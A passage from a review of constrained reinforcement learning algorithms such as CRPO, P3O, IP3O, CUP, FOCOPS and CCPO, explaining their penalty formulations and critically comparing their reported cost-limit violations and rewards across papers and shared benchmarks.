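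The paper reports its results as learning curves, without a table. CRPO's costs fell below the limits sooner than the primal-dual method's and then stayed very close to the limits. The primal-dual method also ended with a feasible policy, but its costs swung further above and below the limits during training, and it earned less reward. This is evidence that CRPO violates the limits less during training, and it is more convincing because the baseline was tuned. But the paper doesn't report cumulative cost or compare CRPO with CPO, and its tasks are far simpler than the robot tasks in the other papers.

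Xu and colleagues also varied η from 0.5 to 10 on Acrobot and found almost identical curves, which they present as robustness. This is a little surprising, because a tolerance of 10 lets the cost exceed the limit by up to 10 without any correction. Perhaps the cost was rarely in the range where changing η would change the step.

### P3O: a penalty with a switch

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine reward and cost in one loss, with a fixed weight κ on the cost. P3O minimizes:

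L_R + κ·max(0, L_C)

L_R = −E[min(r·A_R, clip(r)·A_R)]

L_C = E[max(r·A_C, clip(r)·A_C)] + (1−γ)(J_C(π_k) − d)

Here r is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and clip(r) is r restricted to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The clipping works as in CUP's pseudocode and replaces the trust region. It comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular first-order algorithm.

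Apart from clipping, L_C is the predicted excess over the limit, multiplied by 1−γ. The function max(0, L_C) is called a hinge because it is flat below zero and rises linearly above it. In the shared example, L_C starts at 0.01 × (60 − 50) = 0.1, so the penalty is active. With κ = 20, the value used in the experiments, P3O weights cost 200 times as heavily as FOCOPS does with its weight of 0.1.

When the cost return is 45, L_C starts at −0.05, so P3O initially optimizes only reward. But each update takes many gradient steps on the same data, and P3O recalculates L_C at every step. If the changed policy's predicted cost rises above 50, the penalty takes effect before the agent has run that policy. CRPO doesn't check predicted cost this way within a reward step.

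### Choosing the penalty factor

Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one for any finite κ at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. The multiplier measures how much reward one more unit of permitted cost would bring. If the multiplier is 3 and κ is 5, each unit of cost above the limit adds 3 in reward but 5 in penalty, so exceeding the limit makes the objective worse. Below the limit the penalty is zero and does not distort the solution. If κ exactly equals the multiplier, policies over the limit can tie with the best feasible one, so κ should be slightly larger. A squared penalty lacks this property because its slope is zero at the limit, so for any finite κ, a small enough violation gains more in reward than it loses in penalty.

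The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum minimizes reward loss plus weighted cost over all policies. That holds for convex problems but not necessarily for neural networks. The theorem also concerns a version of the problem that uses the states the new policy would visit, whereas P3O has data only from the old policy. A second theorem limits the resulting error in the loss to:

(1 + κm)·√(2δ)·γ·ε/(1−γ)

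Here m is the number of constraints, δ is the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest expected advantage, for reward or cost, in any state. The error grows with κ because the penalty multiplies any mistake in the predicted cost. With one constraint, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 28ε for κ = 1 and 294ε for κ = 20. In the shared example, the penalty at a cost return of 60 is only 20 × 0.1 = 2. Neither theorem limits the cost return of the next policy, so P3O has no counterpart to CPO's violation bound.

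κ must therefore exceed a multiplier that nobody knows in advance, without being much larger than necessary. Zhang, Shen and colleagues propose either raising κ step by step or rescaling the advantages to a standard range so that one value suits many tasks. They found stable results over a wide range of κ. They do not specify whether the rescaling also applies to the term (1−γ)(J_C(π_k) − d). If it does not, the penalty no longer switches exactly where the predicted cost crosses the limit.

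### P3O's experiments

The main comparison uses five random seeds on versions of ant circle and point gather, two tasks from PCPO's experiments. The costs below have 95% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | AntCircle reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) | PointGather reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 46.18 ± 7.49 | 253.9 | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 4.57 |
| CPO | 57.66 ± 9.42 | 214.5 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 3.11 |
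| FOCOPS | 34.50 ± 11.21 | 232.1 | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 3.14 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 27.71 ± 7.33 | 189.8 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 3.49 |

P3O has a lower cost and a higher reward than CPO on both tasks, although the confidence intervals for cost overlap. Its average cost on PointGather is slightly over the limit. P3O earns more reward than FOCOPS and PPO with a multiplier, but does not have a lower cost on either task. The low cost of FOCOPS on AntCircle may partly reflect its settings. Zhang, Shen and colleagues used λ = 1.5, whereas the FOCOPS paper used 1.0 for circle tasks and reported a cost of 49.9 on its own version of AntCircle.

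The paper reports violations during training through learning curves and a description of them. CPO violated the limit more than P3O did, and the other baselines overshot more while reducing their costs. In a navigation task with two limits, P3O started above one of them and ended within both.

### The missing warning near the limit

With a cost limit of 50, a hinge penalty is zero whether the predicted cost is 20 or 49.9. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) objects that such penalties act only after a violation and give the agent no reason to stay clear of the limit. The first claim is too strong for P3O, whose penalty responds to a predicted violation, but the second is right. A policy with a predicted cost just below 50 can easily have a true cost above it, and P3O leaves no margin for that error.

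Their modification, IP3O, replaces the hinge with a curve that keeps some slope below the limit. If x is the predicted excess, the penalty is proportional to x above the limit and to α(exp(x/α) − 1) below it. The slope falls smoothly as the predicted cost drops, at a rate set by α. With α = 0.5 and x in units of cost, as in the paper's formula, the pressure to reduce cost is 14% of its full strength at a predicted cost of 49, and 2% at 48. At 45 it is nearly zero, so in the shared example IP3O would behave much like P3O until the predicted cost came within a unit or two of the limit.

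This margin reduces the reward. Suppose again that each extra unit of cost brings 3 units of reward, and that the penalty factor is 20. P3O's ideal solution is at a cost of exactly 50, but IP3O's is at about 49.05, where the slope of the penalty has dropped to 3. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem, but this example contradicts it. They concede in their appendix that the incentive restricts the best attainable reward.

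*Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the hinge penalty because its slope changes abruptly at the limit and is the same for a huge violation as for a tiny one. The paper's algorithm, EPO, uses a squared penalty far above the limit and a linear one close to it. It also smooths the corner, so that some pressure to reduce cost remains just below the limit, as in IP3O. In the paper's tests, which used three seeds, P3O's cost fell slowly when it started far above the limit.

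IP3O's results depend on α. Hazra and colleagues found that on two simulated robots, α = 0.1 earned more reward than 0.5 but led to frequent violations, while values above 0.5 hardly improved safety. They used 0.5 for the speed-limit tasks, 0.1 for the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks and 1.0 for a third set. IP3O had the fewest violations overall on the speed-limit tasks and the third set, but not on the navigation tasks, where α was lowest.

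## What happens when other researchers run these algorithms

Most of the results so far come from each algorithm's designers. Other groups have since run the same algorithms as baselines for their own and often get different results, sometimes different enough that a policy that was feasible in the original results is infeasible in the new ones.

### The same algorithm in two papers

The FOCOPS and CUP papers both ran CPO and FOCOPS on the same five tasks, with nearly the same cost limits and ten random seeds each. The table shows the final costs.

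| Task (cost limit) | CPO in the FOCOPS paper | CPO in the CUP paper | FOCOPS in the FOCOPS paper | FOCOPS in the CUP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 100.25 | 120.76 | 102.75 | 101.31 |
| Hopper (83) | 80.39 | 76.6 | 81.84 | 102.3 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 23.88 | 42.07 | 25.29 | 26.54 |
| Humanoid (20) | 15.83 | 26.13 | 18.63 | 20.04 |
| Humanoid circle (50) | 47.9 | 43.64 | 49.9 | 47.73 |

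CPO ends below the cost limit on all five tasks in the FOCOPS paper, but above it on three of them in the CUP paper. On Hopper, FOCOPS ends just under the limit in its own paper but 23% over it in the CUP paper. Chance is unlikely to explain the Hopper gap, because the papers report margins of only about 1 to 1.5 cost units around those two averages.

The rewards differ even more. On Humanoid, FOCOPS earned 4,530 in its own paper and 543 in CUP's, while CPO's reward fell from 3,953 to 327. Both algorithms earned less in the CUP paper on all five tasks. CUP itself earned only 1,067 on Humanoid, so something about the setup, such as shorter training, probably lowered every algorithm's reward on that task, and Yang, Ji and colleagues did not necessarily neglect their baselines. But that can hardly explain Hopper, where FOCOPS earned 14% less reward than in its own paper and had a 25% higher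 cost.

Tuning is another possible explanation for the Hopper result. Zhang and colleagues chose the FOCOPS temperature λ and the maximum value of ν by trying a range of values on the speed-limit tasks. However, they found that other values of λ lowered performance by only 7.4% on average, and that removing the maximum on ν made almost no difference. If they are right, those two settings don't explain the Hopper result either. The cause remains unclear, but differences in code could also matter, especially for CPO, which Zhang and colleagues reimplemented from Achiam's public version.

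The discrepancies weaken the claim that CUP outperforms FOCOPS. In the CUP paper, CUP earned more reward than FOCOPS on all five tasks. Compared with the rewards in the FOCOPS paper, CUP's rewards are higher on only two, Hopper (2,026 against 1,953) and Swimmer (33.4 against 31.9).

PCPO fares worst. In its own paper, it was reportedly the only algorithm to satisfy the constraint on every task. In the CUP paper, it ends above the cost limit on four of five tasks. Its cost is 174.8 on Ant, 70% over the limit, and 74.4 on Swimmer, three times the limit. On Hopper, its cost of 36.6 is far below the limit, but it earns about a tenth of CUP's reward. The two papers use different tasks, so the CUP results don't refute the PCPO results, but they suggest that PCPO's reported performance may not carry over to other problems.

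### Shared tasks and shared code

In 2023, a team based at Peking University released two tools that make such comparisons easier to control. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, includes navigation and speed-limit tasks, and SafePO is a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. A related library, OmniSafe, followed in 2024. Running every algorithm on the same tasks, with the same network and amount of training, leaves fewer possible explanations for a difference in results.

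Belouadah and colleagues used OmniSafe to compare their algorithm, CSPO, with eleven others, including CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Five tasks had speed limits and four involved navigation, all with a cost limit of 25. They trained every algorithm for 10 million steps with five random seeds. On Humanoid, CPO, FOCOPS and PCPO all reached rewards above 4,700, which supports the suspicion that something in CUP's setup lowered rewards.

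Final costs, which they calculated over the last 100 of 500 training epochs, give a mixed picture:

- CPO ended within the limit on Ant (19.6) and Humanoid (18.3), but above it on Hopper (28.1), point goal (26.9), car goal (27.4) and car button (33.3).
- PCPO was within the limit on Ant (18.5), Humanoid (14.7) and Hopper (22.5), and slightly over it on point goal (27.1).
- FOCOPS was within the limit on HalfCheetah (20.3), but over it on Humanoid (26.7), Swimmer (30.2), car goal (31.0) and point goal (30.8).
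- CUP was over the limit on Ant (26.6) and point button (30.1).
- P3O was just within the limit on Hopper (24.4).

PCPO was 26% under the cost limit on Ant here, whereas in the CUP paper it was 70% over. The two versions of the task have different limits, so the costs themselves aren't comparable, but the results still conflict on whether PCPO stays within the limit. PCPO's caution also reduced its reward on Ant, to 1,729 compared with CPO's 3,056.

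Even when the algorithms share code, researchers still have to choose settings for each one. CPO and PCPO both ran with a trust region of δ = 0.01, a hundred times the value used in the PCPO paper. The larger value removes the handicap CPO had in that paper, but it may not suit PCPO, whose projection can already move the policy well outside the trust region.

### How often and for how long

Belouadah and colleagues also track violations over time. They calculate the violation share without the first 30% of training and call it violation frequency. They also measure time to safety, which is the number of 20,000-step epochs between the start of a violation and the return to a feasible policy. If the cost rises above the limit of 25 in epoch 200 and is back within it in epoch 206, the time to safety is six epochs.

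The CSPO paper tabulates results only for algorithms that use a learned multiplier, which leaves out CPO, PCPO and P3O. CSPO also uses a learned multiplier, and while the policy is over the cost limit, it adds a penalty that grows with the excess and is weaker where small parameter changes have a large effect on cost.

In each cell below, the first number is the count of violations and the second is the average time to safety. Each violation must be a single epoch rather than an unbroken stretch of them, since 215 stretches averaging 21.5 epochs would not fit into 500 epochs of training.

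| Task | FOCOPS | CUP | PPO with a multiplier | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal | 215 / 21.5 | 98 / 9.3 | 112 / 7.1 | 66 / 3.1 |
| Point button | 130 / 9.5 | 126 / 12.2 | 83 / 5.1 | 104 / 3.7 |
| Car goal | 201 / 39.5 | 118 / 9.9 | 141 / 7.2 | 117 / 4.2 |
| Car button | 210 / 11.4 | 161 / 10.4 | 214 / 11.8 | 116 / 4.5 |
| Ant | 150 / 24.0 | 125 / 21.4 | 122 / 14.0 | 123 / 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 79 / 8.1 | 36 / 6.3 | 140 / 9.7 | 101 / 4.9 |
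| HalfCheetah | 117 / 35.7 | 90 / 30.5 | 110 / 26.3 | 40 / 8.2 |
| Hopper | 111 / 14.1 | 91 / 23.7 | 83 / 20.7 | 13 / 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 50 / 77.5 | 94 / 38.5 | 28 / 8.7 | 20 / 4.4 |

On point goal, FOCOPS exceeded the limit in 215 epochs. That is 61% of the epochs after the first 30% of training, or 43% if the count covers all of training. A typical violation lasted about 430,000 steps. CUP had fewer violations than FOCOPS on eight of nine tasks and recovered faster on seven.

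In this experiment, the more elaborate updates of FOCOPS and CUP did not consistently improve on PPO with a learned multiplier, a simple Lagrangian baseline. The baseline had fewer violations than FOCOPS on seven tasks and recovered faster than CUP on seven. CUP had fewer violations than the baseline on five tasks and more on four.

The settings make it hard to know why. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.035 for PPO and CSPO but 0.01 for FOCOPS and CUP, so the multipliers of FOCOPS and CUP may have reacted more slowly. When Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting value and learning rate of PPO's multiplier elsewhere in the paper, some choices led to long violations or large swings in cost, and others to overcautious policies. They don't report a similar test for FOCOPS or CUP. They also chose CSPO's main parameter separately for the two families of tasks, using 0.85 for speed limits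 and 0.3 for navigation.

CSPO has the shortest time to safety in every row of the table, but not always the fewest violations. CUP violated the limit about a third as often as CSPO on Humanoid. An algorithm scores well on time to safety if its cost quickly returns below the limit, even if it crosses the limit often. For example, a policy that exceeds the limit every other epoch has a time to safety of one epoch, the best possible score. Neither metric depends on the size of the violation.

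With five seeds, some of these averages are also very uncertain. CUP averaged 98 violations on point goal with a standard deviation of 109, and FOCOPS took an average of 77.5 epochs to become safe on Swimmer with a standard deviation of 76. FOCOPS's 77.5 epochs are also more than its total of 50 violating epochs on Swimmer, so the two figures cannot cover the same stretch of training in the same runs.

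### Violation rates at the end of training

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, November 2026) also includes P3O and CPO in its comparison. It introduces CCPO, which learns to predict the long-term risk of entering an unsafe state. When the step that would raise reward conflicts with the step that would lower risk, CCPO removes from each the part that works against the other, then combines them.

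They tested it on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with different simulated robots, using five seeds. The table gives the episode violation rate and then the reward, both averaged over the last 10% of training.

| Task | CPO | FOCOPS | CUP | P3O | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal | 50.2% / 22.4 | 61.8% / 9.2 | 41.1% / 21.0 | 17.4% / 6.8 | 4.9% / 23.7 |
| Car goal | 46.9% / 12.7 | 62.4% / 13.1 | 16.5% / −1.4 | 12.6% / 7.8 | 0.5% / 28.6 |
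| Doggo goal | 4.8% / 25.7 | 7.8% / 9.9 | 2.1% / 17.5 | 1.8% / 18.2 | 0.3% / 25.1 |
| Racecar goal | 26.1% / 17.7 | 8.1% / 1.9 | 15.2% / 4.0 | 7.3% / 0.6 | 4.5% / 13.9 |

Among the four older algorithms, P3O has the lowest violation rate on every task. But it earns less reward than CPO on every task and the least of all on point goal and racecar goal, and a robot that barely pursues its goal has fewer chances to run into anything. CUP also violates the constraint less often and earns less reward than CPO on all four tasks, though its reward on point goal is only slightly lower. FOCOPS violates the constraint more often than CPO on three tasks, without a clear gain in reward on any of them.

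Hao and colleagues don't define the episode violation rate or state a cost limit for the baselines, so it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the rate is the share of episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit, an algorithm that keeps its average cost exactly at the limit satisfies its constraint but could easily have a rate near 50%, which is CPO's rate on point goal. If a single unsafe step is enough for an episode to count, the measure is even harsher on the older algorithms, because they are designed to use up their permitted cost. CCPO aims to avoid unsafe states altogether, so part of its lead may come from the choice of measure.

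Results still differ between papers that use the shared tasks. In the two recent comparisons, CPO earned almost the same reward on point goal, 22.6 in Belouadah et al. and 22.4 in Hao et al., but on car goal it earned 26.7 in the first and 12.7 in the second.

Hao and colleagues also ran a braking test whose optimal solution they could compute. A car must stop before reaching an obstacle while braking as smoothly as possible. After 1,600 updates, they evaluated each policy from the same 15 combinations of distance and speed. CPO stopped in time from all 15, but its driving cost averaged 39% above the optimum. P3O, CUP and PPO with a multiplier each failed from at least one starting point. CCPO stopped in time from all 15 and came within 1.05% of the optimum. This test is again stricter than the constraints the older algorithms are designed to satisfy.

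### How far to trust these comparisons

Both recent comparisons come from researchers who were introducing a rival algorithm, as does the 2025 comparison by Hazra and colleagues, who were introducing IP3O. They have an obvious interest in showing a large gap between their own method and the rest, but less reason to favor one baseline over another. Their results are therefore more credible as rankings of the older algorithms than as evidence for the new ones.

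The best-supported result is that CUP violates the limit less often than FOCOPS. Belouadah and colleagues found this on eight of nine tasks and Hao and colleagues on three of four, and neither group designed either algorithm. Both comparisons include navigation tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues developed and tuned FOCOPS on speed-limit and circle tasks, so better settings might narrow the gap. Only one paper reports a lower violation rate for P3O than for CPO, FOCOPS and CUP, and it does not define its measure.

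The new figures show little about violations early in training. Violation frequency excludes the first 30% of training, and the table from Hao and colleagues covers only the last 10%, so both can leave out the period when an agent does the most damage. Both papers include learning curves for all of training, but curves averaged over a few seeds are a poor substitute for a reported total of violations.

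CRPO does not appear in any of these comparisons, including those in the CUP paper and those by Belouadah and colleagues and Hao and colleagues. Hao and colleagues test PCRPO, a 2024 algorithm that coordinates conflicting reward and safety gradients, but its results are not direct evidence about CRPO. The abbreviation PCPO is also ambiguous, because a 2025 algorithm, Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, shares it. The CSPO comparison uses the 2020 projection method.

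Researchers with no algorithm of their own in the comparison could provide a more neutral test, but no such test seems to cover all five. The Safety Gym study by Ray and colleagues introduced no new algorithm, but one of its authors had created CPO, and the study appeared before any of the five successors. Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe come closer, though three of CUP's authors also worked on both. All of these comparisons took place in simulation, where a collision only adds to a counter and researchers can restart training freely.
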